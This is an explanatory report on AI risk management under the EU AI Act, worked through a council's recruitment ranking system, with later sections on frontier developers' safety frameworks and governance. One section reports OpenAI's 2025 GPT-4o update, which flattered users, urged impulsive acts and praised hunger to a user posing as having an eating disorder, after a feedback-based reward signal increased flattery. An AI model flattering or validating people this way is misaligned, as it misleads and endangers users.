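Technical documentation includes a description of the risk management system, so it overlaps with the risk management file. A provider can cross-reference the two to avoid writing everything twice. According to Naderi and colleagues, one set of quality management documents can cover all the provider's systems, but each system needs its own evidence. A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 helps mainly with the shared documents. Naderi and colleagues find that ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps with the new standard most on governance and least on controls for individual products.

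However, they are wrong that every high-risk system needs a third-party assessment, because Article 43 lets providers of recruitment systems check their own compliance. So nobody outside the vendor has to read its technical documentation before the council starts using the ranking.

Applicants have no right under the Act to read the file. Freshfields notes that rejected applicants may have a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Applicants can also find limited information in the EU's public database, where public bodies must register their use of high-risk systems and include a summary of their FRIA.

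The retention periods differ, and some may prove too short. The ten years run from when the system goes on the market, so they could end while a long-lived product is still in use. The draft standard's rule would prevent this because it covers the system's whole lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep automatic logs for at least six months. If the council deleted its logs after six months and an applicant complained in the eighth, it might be impossible to reconstruct the ranking. The council should keep its logs until the time limit for discrimination claims has passed, and then delete them.

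Records also need dates and version numbers, because a correct test result can belong to the wrong version of the software. Labelling mistakes are easy to make. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives the correct title for the quality management standard but the number of the risk management standard, so a vendor that searched by number would find the wrong document.

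### A complete register entry

A *risk register* is a list of risks with the decisions made about each one. The entry below uses the figures for the council's 5,000 qualified applicants a year, 1,000 of whom have a career gap. The dates, tests and job titles are illustrative.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | Risk 14, version 3, for ranking software 2.4 |
| Hazard | The system treats a career gap as a sign of a weaker applicant |
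| Hazardous situation | A qualified person with a gap applies, and recruiters do not read applications that the system marks as unqualified |
| Harm | The person loses the chance of an interview, often for a reason connected with health or family |
| Risk before controls | The system wrongly rejects 100 people with gaps a year (10%) and 160 others (4%) |
| Limits, set on 11 January 2027 | No more than 200 wrongful rejections a year; an error rate for people with gaps of no more than 1.5 times the rate for others; no increase in errors for anyone else |
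| Risk owner | The vendor's head of product |
| Control 1: design | New scoring method. Owner: the vendor's lead engineer |
| Control 2: protective measure | A recruiter reads every rejected application with a career gap. Owner: the council's HR manager |
| Control 3: information | The instructions give the error rates and the time needed for control 2. Owner: the vendor's head of product |
| Test evidence for control 1 | The system wrongly rejected 200 of 4,000 qualified test applicants with gaps (5%) and 320 of 8,000 without (4%). The ratio is 1.25, with a plausible range of 1.05 to 1.49 |
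| Test evidence for control 2 | Council recruiters spotted 160 of the 200 mistakes (80%), with no deadline |
| Known weakness | All the test applications had visible gaps |
| Residual risk | About 10 people with gaps (1%) and 160 others (4%) a year, or 170 in total |
| New risk from the controls | Only people with gaps get a second reading. See risk 31 |
| Approval | The vendor's head of risk, 15 March 2027, on condition that the council carries out control 2 |
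| Next review | 15 September 2027, or earlier if the software changes, the council drops control 2, or complaints suggest a hidden penalty |

Without the second reading, the system would wrongly reject 210 people a year, which is over the limit. The vendor therefore has to get the council's agreement to the second reading before it approves the entry, and the HR manager needs to know that dropping the check would reopen the decision. If 500 unqualified applicants with gaps also apply, recruiters would have to reread up to 550 rejected applications a year, or 22 in each of the 25 recruitment rounds. That is manageable only if the HR manager allows time for it.

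Risk 31 is less obvious because, after the second reading, people without gaps face four times the error rate of people with them. The controls haven't made anyone worse off, and the entry meets all three limits, but an applicant without a gap could reasonably ask why nobody rereads their application. Rereading every rejected application, about 208 in each round, would defeat much of the purpose of buying the system. The head of risk might instead ask the council to reread a random sample.

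### Who decides at each stage?

The register shows who owns one risk. The vendor and the council also need to agree on who makes the larger decisions, from whether to build the system to what happens to its data when it is no longer used. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| Stage | Who decides | Who does the work | Who is consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conception | The vendor's chief executive decides whether to build it | Product and legal staff define its purpose | Recruiters, applicants' groups and a trade union |
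| Design and development | The vendor's head of risk approves the controls | Engineers and a risk analyst | A discrimination lawyer and people with career gaps |
| Verification and validation | The head of risk compares the results with the limits | Testers who did not build the feature | Recruiters and disabled applicants |
| Deployment | The council's chief executive decides whether to use it | The HR manager completes the FRIA and trains recruiters | The vendor, the data protection officer and staff representatives |
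| Operation and monitoring | The head of risk decides on changes to the product; the HR manager can suspend its use | The vendor's support staff and the council's recruiters | Applicants who have complained |
| Retirement | The council decides when to stop using it | IT staff at both organisations archive or delete data | The data protection officer and legal staff |

Two decision-makers are needed during operation because the vendor and the council control different things. The HR manager should be able to suspend the ranking without the vendor's permission. Only the vendor can change the software, but each change may affect every council that uses it.

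### Would the fields still say what happened?

A safety case tests whether the facts in a register support the conclusion. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written safety cases. The vendor might begin its own by claiming that the ranking is acceptably safe for qualified applicants with career gaps. It could then argue that the new scoring method makes fewer mistakes and that recruiters catch most of the rest, using the test results to support both points.

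But the second argument also assumes that the system can recognise a career gap, because otherwise it would not send the application to a recruiter. There is no evidence that it can do so when applicants describe months of illness as "freelance work". The register mentions the tests' use of visible gaps as a weakness. The safety case shows that this weakness matters because the same applicants could miss out on both controls.

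People using this method can begin with the conclusion they want. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the danger, largely because those involved already assumed the aircraft was safe. The vendor should therefore ask someone outside the product team to try to prove the claim wrong.

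### How well do organisations assign roles and keep records?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is patchy, but it points to weaknesses in both. None of the organisations in FRA's interviews assessed fundamental rights in a structured way, so their records probably did not contain a complete analysis of rights, even if they were otherwise well kept.

The fairness study of two recruitment processes shows a smaller problem with roles. The university school had someone in charge of overseeing recruitment, but two analysts who studied the process step by step missed the role. A new employee or an outside auditor might also have missed it.

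Records can also be late or incomplete, as with xAI's privacy assessment of Grok Imagine and X's annual risk reports. Both companies had documents with the right titles, so a check that only counted documents would have missed the problem.

None of this shows how common such failures are, because both studies were small and regulators investigated X and xAI only after something had gone wrong. Article 17 does not yet apply to recruitment vendors, so a vendor with a missing file today is not necessarily breaking the law.

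### Do records protect the public or the company?

Critics can argue that this paperwork mainly protects the company, which writes the file, chooses the tests and decides how to describe the results. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires quality management documents to be suitable for auditors, while the applicants who bear the risk never see them. After an accident, a thick file can help a company argue that it took reasonable care. Lawyers may also advise staff not to write down their doubts, much as some consultants told medical device manufacturers to keep cost analyses in a separate document.

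Much of this is true, but records can also be used against the company that wrote them. The Canadian commissioner could compare xAI's assessment with what had happened, and the European Commission used Meta's own risk reports in its case over scam adverts. The vendor could hardly tell a court in 2029 that the hidden penalty was a surprise if its own register showed that it had known since March 2027.

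However, documents do little for applicants if nobody reads them. In both cases, a regulator had to demand or read them, and did so after people had suffered harm.

Before it signs the contract, the council could require the right to read the risk management file, have an independent expert check the tests, and publish the error rates for people with and without career gaps. The vendor may object that the file contains trade secrets, and Article 25 does protect these when companies share information. But the council could publish the error rates without revealing how the software works, and applicants would then have some basis for asking whether the system had treated them fairly.

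## What happens to the analysis after release?

In its risk register, the vendor estimated that its system would wrongly reject 170 qualified applicants a year, within its limit of 200. The estimate assumed that 1,000 of the 5,000 qualified applicants would have a career gap, and that recruiters would catch 80% of the system's mistakes about them.

Suppose a large local factory closes, and the number of qualified applicants with gaps doubles to 2,000. At the same error rate, the system marks 100 of them as unqualified instead of 50. Recruiters have twice as many applications to reread in the same time, so they catch only half of the mistakes. The council now wrongly rejects 50 people with gaps and 160 others, and the total of 210 is over the limit even though the software has not changed.

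Other changes are less visible. Applicants start writing CVs with chatbots, so polished wording no longer reveals much about them. The council replaces its website, and the new form sends dates in a different order. Recruiters who questioned the ranking in the first month may trust it by the sixth. The vendor may also update the system, or the company that supplies its language model may update the model.

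### Monitoring the system in use

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to actively collect performance data throughout a system's life and use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Only waiting for complaints would not satisfy this duty. Providers must also write a post-market monitoring plan. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the Commission to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before most duties for recruitment systems begin.

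Under CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286, monitoring continues until nobody uses the system, even if the provider stopped selling it years earlier. The provider also defines in advance what counts as a breach of its objectives, which could be a single event, several events within a period, or a gradual shift. For example, the vendor might investigate whenever the share of applicants with gaps rises by half, because its estimate of the risk depends on that share.

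The vendor can see the scores but not whether a rejected applicant was qualified. The draft tells providers that cannot detect problems alone to put monitoring requirements in the instructions for use. The vendor could ask the council to reread a random sample of rejected applications and report any mistakes.

It is unclear when these duties start for recruitment systems. The 2026 amendment did not postpone Article 72 or Article 73, which covers serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But the amendment did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The vendor could therefore argue that its ranking will not legally be high-risk until 2 December 2027 and that it has nothing to report before then. Starting to monitor earlier would still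 be sensible, because the vendor needs the data to know whether its own limits hold.

### Reporting serious incidents

A *serious incident* is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
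- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report it to the market surveillance authority in the country where it happened. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires a report as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused the incident, or that it probably did, and sets these final deadlines:

| Type of incident | Latest report after awareness |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people in several EU countries | 2 days |
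| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

CEN-CENELEC's draft leaves widespread infringements out of the two-day reporting category, so a vendor that followed it literally could report illegal discrimination across several countries 13 days late.

The career-gap penalty could be a serious incident if it breaks EU law on disability discrimination, even if nobody dies or goes to hospital. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, according to the law firm Hunton, an incident or malfunction may include misclassification or a significant drop in accuracy. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced the draft on 26 September 2025, almost eight weeks after the deadline in Article 73. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected the final version to apply from August 2026.

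The reporting period can begin before the provider knows about the incident, because it runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If the council found the discrimination on 1 March and told the vendor on 10 March, the vendor might have only six days left to report it. The contract should require the council to pass on such information within a day. A provider that is short of time may send an incomplete report first.

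The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. An engineer who finds the penalty will want to retrain the system right away, so the vendor should first save a copy of the faulty version, with its settings and logs. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

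### What the council must do, and how the vendor corrects a fault

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to its instructions. If the council has reason to think following those instructions puts people's health, safety or rights at risk, it must tell the vendor and the authority without undue delay and stop using the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the vendor immediately and then the authority.

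Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to believe its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct it, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it. It must also inform the system's deployers. Under CEN-CENELEC's draft, the provider should look for the same fault in its other products and check afterwards that the correction worked.

The draft also tells providers to deal with the consequences of a fault. Retraining the ranking does not help the people it has already rejected. The council could reread their applications and invite the qualified applicants to the next suitable round, if it still has their details.

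### How to review a change

For a planned update, the vendor could work through these steps:

1. Describe the change and give the new version a number.
2. List the entries in the risk register that depend on the changed part.
3. Search for hazards that the old version did not have.
4. Test both versions on the same applications, against the limits already set.
5. Decide whether the law requires a new assessment of the whole system.
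6. Have the head of risk approve the change, then update the documents and tell the council.
7. Release it to a few customers first, and keep the old version ready.

The vendor learns of an unplanned change, often called *drift*, from an unexpected figure. After the factory closes, for example, the council might report that recruiters are rereading 44 applications a round instead of 22. The vendor first checks the figure for counting errors. If it is right, the council can limit the harm, perhaps by giving recruiters more time, while the vendor looks for the cause. The vendor then recalculates the risk and finds that the total has passed 200. Retraining the software would be a poor remedy, because it works as well as before and the problem is the recruiters' lack of time.

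### When is a change a substantial modification?

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider carries out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

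| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The vendor corrects the order of past jobs on the screen | No, because compliance and purpose stay the same |
| The vendor retrains the ranking each month, within limits it tested and documented in advance | No, because the first assessment covered it |
| The vendor starts selling the ranking for choosing whom to promote | Yes, because the purpose is new |
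| The vendor replaces the language model without having planned to | Probably, if the replacement affects accuracy, oversight or another requirement |
| A factory closes and more applicants have gaps | No, because the system is the same, but the vendor must update its risk analysis |

The exception for planned changes could become a loophole if providers described the changes vaguely. A sentence such as "we may improve the model" should not count as describing a planned change. CEN-CENELEC's draft suggests documenting the expected effect on performance, the test methods, numerical limits and the combined effect of all planned changes. The combined effect matters because ten updates that each add 0.2 percentage points to the error rate would raise it from 4% to 6%.

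After a substantial modification, the new assessment covers all the requirements, including data, logging and human oversight. The vendor can presumably reuse any evidence unaffected by the change. The council should also update its fundamental rights impact assessment if any of the answers in it have changed.

A recruitment vendor decides for itself whether a change to its system is substantial. It has an incentive to decide that the change is not, because a substantial change requires a new conformity assessment, which the vendor also carries out itself. The Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, which may leave less open to interpretation. The vendor should record the reasons for its decision, but it has to review the risks either way.

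### A worked change: replacing the language model

Suppose the vendor starts ranking applicants with a newer language model. Tests show fewer mistakes for both groups of applicants. But the new model writes dates in a different format, so the software that looks for career gaps now misses half of them. Applications with missed gaps never reach a recruiter for a second reading.

| Qualified applicants per year | Old model | New model | New model with dates repaired |
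|---|---|---|---|
| No gap, wrongly rejected | 160 (4%) | 120 (3%) | 120 (3%) |
| With a gap, wrongly marked as unqualified | 50 (5%) | 40 (4%) | 40 (4%) |
| Of these, sent to a recruiter | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Of these, rescued by the recruiter (80%) | 40 | 16 | 32 |
| With a gap, wrongly rejected in the end | 10 | 24 | 8 |
| Total wrongly rejected | 170 | 144 | 128 |

Without the repair, the new model meets all three of the vendor's limits. The total falls, people with gaps do not have a higher error rate than others, and nobody without a gap is worse off. But the number of people with gaps who lose their chance rises from 10 to 24.

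The vendor's earlier test of the second reading would not have caught this, because it gave recruiters 200 mistakes to look at without checking whether the software would send those mistakes to them. The new model needs a test of the whole path, from the application to the recruiter's desk.

Existing tests also find mainly hazards that are already known. The new model might favour CVs that a chatbot has polished, or be worse than the previous model at noticing when someone has listed a period of illness as "freelance work". Step 3 is meant to find such differences.

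The vendor could next run the new model alongside the old one for one recruitment round, without showing recruiters the new model's results. About 60 of 400 applications would have gaps, so the trial could reveal a broken part that made the system find only 30. But a trial of this size cannot reveal a small shift in fairness, because with only about 200 qualified applicants, the difference between a 3% and a 4% error rate is two people, which could easily be chance.

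Replacing the model after 2 December 2027 would also probably count as a significant design change, and the system would then lose the legal relief for systems already on the market. For a ranking intended for councils, that relief ends on 2 August 2030 anyway.

### What if the supplier changes the model without notice?

Many companies use a language model over the internet and never hold a copy, so the supplier can change it overnight. The vendor may then be selling a ranking that nobody has assessed, and the vendor is still responsible for it.

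The vendor's best protection is to use a fixed version of the model, if the supplier offers one, and to agree a notice period in the contract. These measures give the vendor more time, but suppliers eventually retire old versions, so it may have to switch on the supplier's timetable. It should start testing the replacement when the supplier announces the retirement date.

The vendor can also run the same 1,000 test applications every night and compare the results. Language models can give slightly different answers to the same question, so the vendor first needs to know how many rankings normally change. If 5 applicants usually move across the cut-off and one night 60 do, the vendor can pause the ranking and call the supplier. This test works only for the kinds of application in the set, so it would miss a change that affected people with foreign degrees if none of the 1,000 applicants had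 one.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

A supplier can also misjudge its own update. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that when one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, ChatGPT praised hunger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

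The sycophantic GPT-4o update was routine work. ChatGPT's version of the model had already had five major updates, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025). This one combined several training changes, including a new reward signal based on user feedback. According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a summary of the company's account, the combination weakened the main reward signal, and the feedback probably increased the model's flattery.

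The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model before release, and in a small A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off". FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) emphasises that they raised these concerns before the launch. The testers' instructions covered tone and style but did not explicitly mention flattery.

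OpenAI released the update because it gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease. The numbers were poor evidence on this point. People often like flattery, so a test of what users prefer can reward the fault it should catch. The council could make the same mistake by asking recruiters whether they are happy with the ranking, since they may well prefer one that confirms their first impressions.

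OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and would add an "alpha" testing phase. These changes address the weakness, but they still depend on someone identifying the problem. It would be unreasonable to block a release every time a tester makes a vague remark, but such a remark can justify a few more days of testing to find out what the tester has noticed.

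### What complaints and incident databases miss

Unlike ChatGPT users, who could see the flattery for themselves, rejected applicants see only that they were rejected. If one in a hundred of the 170 people whom the council wrongly rejects each year complained, it would receive one or two complaints a year.

CEN-CENELEC's draft defines a complaint as a claim that a system breaks legal requirements or causes harm. An applicant who writes "I don't understand why you turned me down" has claimed neither, so the council might not count the message as a complaint. It should record such messages anyway, because several from people who have been ill could be the first sign that the system penalises illness.

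Incident databases depend even more on publicity. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, with which the European Commission wants to align its own reporting, finds cases through news coverage. It is useful for learning what kinds of harm have occurred, and vendors can search it for possible hazards. But it cannot show how often harm occurs, because nobody knows how many times people used the systems without incident.

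Mandatory reports should capture some cases that never reach the news, but someone still has to notice the harm and connect it to the system. The law can also leave gaps. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the separate rules for general-purpose models covered a security incident at OpenAI in July but may not cover future ones.

Random checks don't depend on anyone complaining. The council rejects about 5,170 people a year, 170 of them wrongly. If recruiters carefully reread 100 of those applications at random, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake, but only an 18% chance of finding at least one of the 10 wrongly rejected people with career gaps. If they took all 100 from the roughly 510 rejected applicants with gaps, the second chance would rise to 89%. Sampling works best when the council already knows which group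 to worry about.

### Utah's AI prescriptions: what can the checks detect?

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The pilot covers 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately is a sensible precaution, because a good record on blood pressure tablets is weak evidence that the system handles psychiatric drugs well. Sampling a percentage, rather than a fixed number each week, also keeps the share of renewals checked from shrinking as the service expands.

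On 20 April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state offices for professional licensing and AI policy replied the next day (DOPL and OAIP, 2026), and the pilot continued. OAIP describes these agreements as 12-month tests that temporarily remove rules and do not endorse the technology. Such a test is more informative if the state decides beforehand how many mistakes would end it.

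New prescriptions are riskier than renewals because no doctor has already chosen the drug. Suppose another pilot lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments to new patients. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians review the decisions for the next 400 patients after the system makes them. They then check a sample of 20 decisions each week.

The table shows the chance that physicians would see at least one wrong prescription, assuming that each patient gets one prescription and that the physicians recognise every mistake.

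| True rate of wrong prescriptions | First 100 patients | First 500 patients | One weekly sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 95% | Almost 100% | 46% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 2% |

Checking the first 500 cases is thus likely to reveal common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. Even if physicians found no mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, or 60 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients. Doctronic's checks have the same limit. The first 250 renewals in a drug class have a 92% chance of including a mistake that affects 1 renewal in 100, but only a 22% chance if it affects 1 in 1,000.

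Faults that affect only a small group are even harder to detect. Suppose 2% of patients are pregnant, and the system gives one in ten of them an unsuitable treatment. The first 100 patients would include about two pregnant women, so physicians would have only a 19% chance of seeing the fault before they stopped approving prescriptions in advance. From the 101st patient onwards, a review can correct a mistake, but the patient may already have started the treatment.

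Physicians who read the same answers as the AI may also miss what a patient left out. A side effect that appears after six weeks will not show up in a review on the first day, so the company also needs to hear from patients later.

A narrow scope would make these limits easier to accept. If the AI could choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, it could not prescribe isotretinoin capsules, a strong acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Restricting the list limits the harm a mistake can do, which sampling cannot do. If the company replaced the underlying model, the 500 reviews would be evidence about the old one, and the count should start again.

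### Retirement

The AI Act has no separate article on retiring a system, but some duties continue until the system is no longer used. If the vendor stops selling the ranking in 2030 and the council uses it until 2032, the vendor has to keep monitoring it for those two years. By then the vendor may have lost the engineers who understood the ranking, so the contract should set a date after which the council may no longer use it.

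CEN-CENELEC's draft requires the provider to specify how it will destroy or archive data when it decommissions a system. Some records have to outlast the system, so the vendor and the council should separate these from the rest and name someone to delete them once they no longer have to be kept.

The council also needs another way to shortlist. If recruiters go back to reading all 400 applications in each round by hand, they may get tired and make more mistakes than the ranking did. The council should analyse the hazards of the replacement process before it switches off the ranking.

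## How do developers of the most capable AI models manage risk?

The vendor's hiring system may run on a language model from another company. The vendor can base its risk analysis on one intended purpose, ranking job applicants, but the model's developer cannot, because it sells the same model to hospitals, programmers and students.

The largest developers work backwards from a few outcomes so severe that even a small chance of them matters, such as an epidemic caused by a biological weapon. They ask what a model would have to be able to do to make each outcome possible. A *capability threshold* is the point at which such an ability calls for stronger safeguards. Developers set out their thresholds, and what they will do when a model reaches one, in a *safety framework*.

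This approach leaves out most everyday harm. A penalty for career gaps will never reach a threshold set for catastrophe, so the vendor cannot rely on a developer's safety framework in place of its own analysis.

### From a feared outcome to a release decision

Frameworks differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. The developer chooses which severe outcomes to track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in 2025, tracks biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.
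2. It works out how each outcome could happen, including who might attempt it and where a model would help most. The threat profiles in NIST AI 800-1 do the same job.
3. It sets the thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could open up new ones.
4. It tests the model against the thresholds.
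5. It adds safeguards if the model has reached a threshold. These might include a filter for questions about dangerous viruses, and security to stop thieves copying the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned.
6. Someone decides whether the remaining risk is low enough. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during the development of a Critical one.
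7. The developer publishes some or all of its reasoning.

Developers use the threshold because nobody can estimate how often the harm would occur. The council can count wrongful rejections, but there is no record of AI-assisted epidemics from which to calculate a rate. A developer can measure whether a model helps a biology student plan a laboratory procedure, which is useful evidence about one step towards an epidemic. It does not show how many people would attempt the other steps or how often they would succeed.

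A test also becomes less useful once a model passes nearly every task, because the developer can't tell how far the model's abilities exceed what the test measures. A commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that this had happened to the best task-based tests of automated research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before.

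Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. The same commentary describes an 11-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had to revise its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A developer that checked only whether the classifier existed would have recorded the safeguard as complete.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

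The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and stricter ones for those with *systemic risk*, meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. According to the European Commission, the stricter rules apply to only a few providers.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how those providers can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, but the Act still binds it, so it must show compliance another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's Safety and Security chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

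The chapter contains ten commitments. Five of them correspond closely to the work of the hiring vendor.

| Subject | What a signatory commits to do |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Search for systemic risks through a structured process, and always assess four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation |
| Risk acceptance | Define risk tiers in advance, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable |
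| Responsibility | Assign oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and independent assurance to named parts of the company |
| Model reports | Give the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally before release |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The division of responsibility resembles the three lines model, with a board committee above the three lines. The deadlines for reporting incidents follow those for high-risk systems, except that a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights.

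Under the Code, as in prEN 18228, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. A signatory has to explain its risk tiers and submit them to the AI Office, but the Code sets no maximum probability for, for example, a successful biological attack. Two developers could therefore test equally capable models and reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable, even though both followed the Code.

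### California, New York and the Federal Trade Commission

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It places the most duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new model, and send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

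New York's amended RAISE Act is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

| Rules | Position in early December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for models with systemic risk | In force since 2 August 2025; the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
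| SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026; the state's attorney general can enforce it | 1 million dollars per violation |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | 1 million dollars, then 3 million for later violations |

A million-dollar penalty is trivial to a company with revenue in the billions. SB 53 probably has more effect by attaching legal consequences to voluntary promises. A developer chooses what goes into its framework, but it can break the law by ignoring a commitment it has published. This also gives lawyers a reason to keep the commitments vague.

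OpenAI (2026) responded to these laws in May by publishing a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework. It explains how the company's practices fit the Californian law and the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has begun to ask for the evidence behind such documents. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it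 designs its models.

The FTC doesn't need an AI law to investigate false claims about safeguards, because it already has power over unfair and deceptive business practices. If a company told customers that it blocked certain requests, but its records showed an 11-month gap, investigators could ask when the company learned of the gap. They would be judging what the company told consumers, so a company that had honestly described a weak safeguard might face little risk of FTC action.

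### Who decides, and who can object?

The three best-known frameworks all leave the final decision with the company.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Company leadership, including a Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints | Internal councils (September 2025 version) |
| Who can object inside | Staff, who can report breaches of the policy anonymously; the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Safety Advisory Group; the board, which can reverse a decision | The councils that review safety |
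| Who checks from outside | METR and other evaluators with access to the company | Outside evaluators, when the company arranges it | Outside evaluators, when the company arranges it |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of senior safety staff from across the company. According to AiNews, it can recommend a release, ask for stronger protections or propose a delay, but the leadership makes the final decision. The group is therefore in much the same position as the vendor's head of risk would be without the power to postpone a release.

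The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses members of the company's board. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The power to approve reviewers is an improvement, because a company that picks its own can avoid difficult ones. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set up the anonymous channel through which employees send complaints to the Responsible Scaling Officer. An employee with a complaint about that officer would need another route.

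A formal right to object has little effect if people are afraid to use it. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

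The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, all three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

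Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. A company has to protect some information, and a safety researcher can mishandle it. But if the rules on talking to an evaluator are unclear, cautious employees will say less than they are allowed to, and the evaluator will not know what it has missed. Giving both staff and the evaluator a written list of what staff may share would remove much of the doubt.

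The law only partly protects staff who speak to outside evaluators. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR. The EU Code treats openness to challenge, and not punishing staff who inform the authorities, as signs of a healthy risk culture, but this does not protect every conversation with an evaluator either.

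### What the graders found

Two projects have scored the frameworks and the companies behind them.

| Grading | Criteria | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, July 2025 | 33 indicators in six areas | Anthropic C+, OpenAI C, Google DeepMind C− |
| The same index, December 2025 | 35 indicators in six areas | Anthropic C+, OpenAI C+, Google DeepMind C |
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, December 2025 | 65 criteria in four areas: identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governance | 12 companies scored between 8% and 35%, with a median of 18% |

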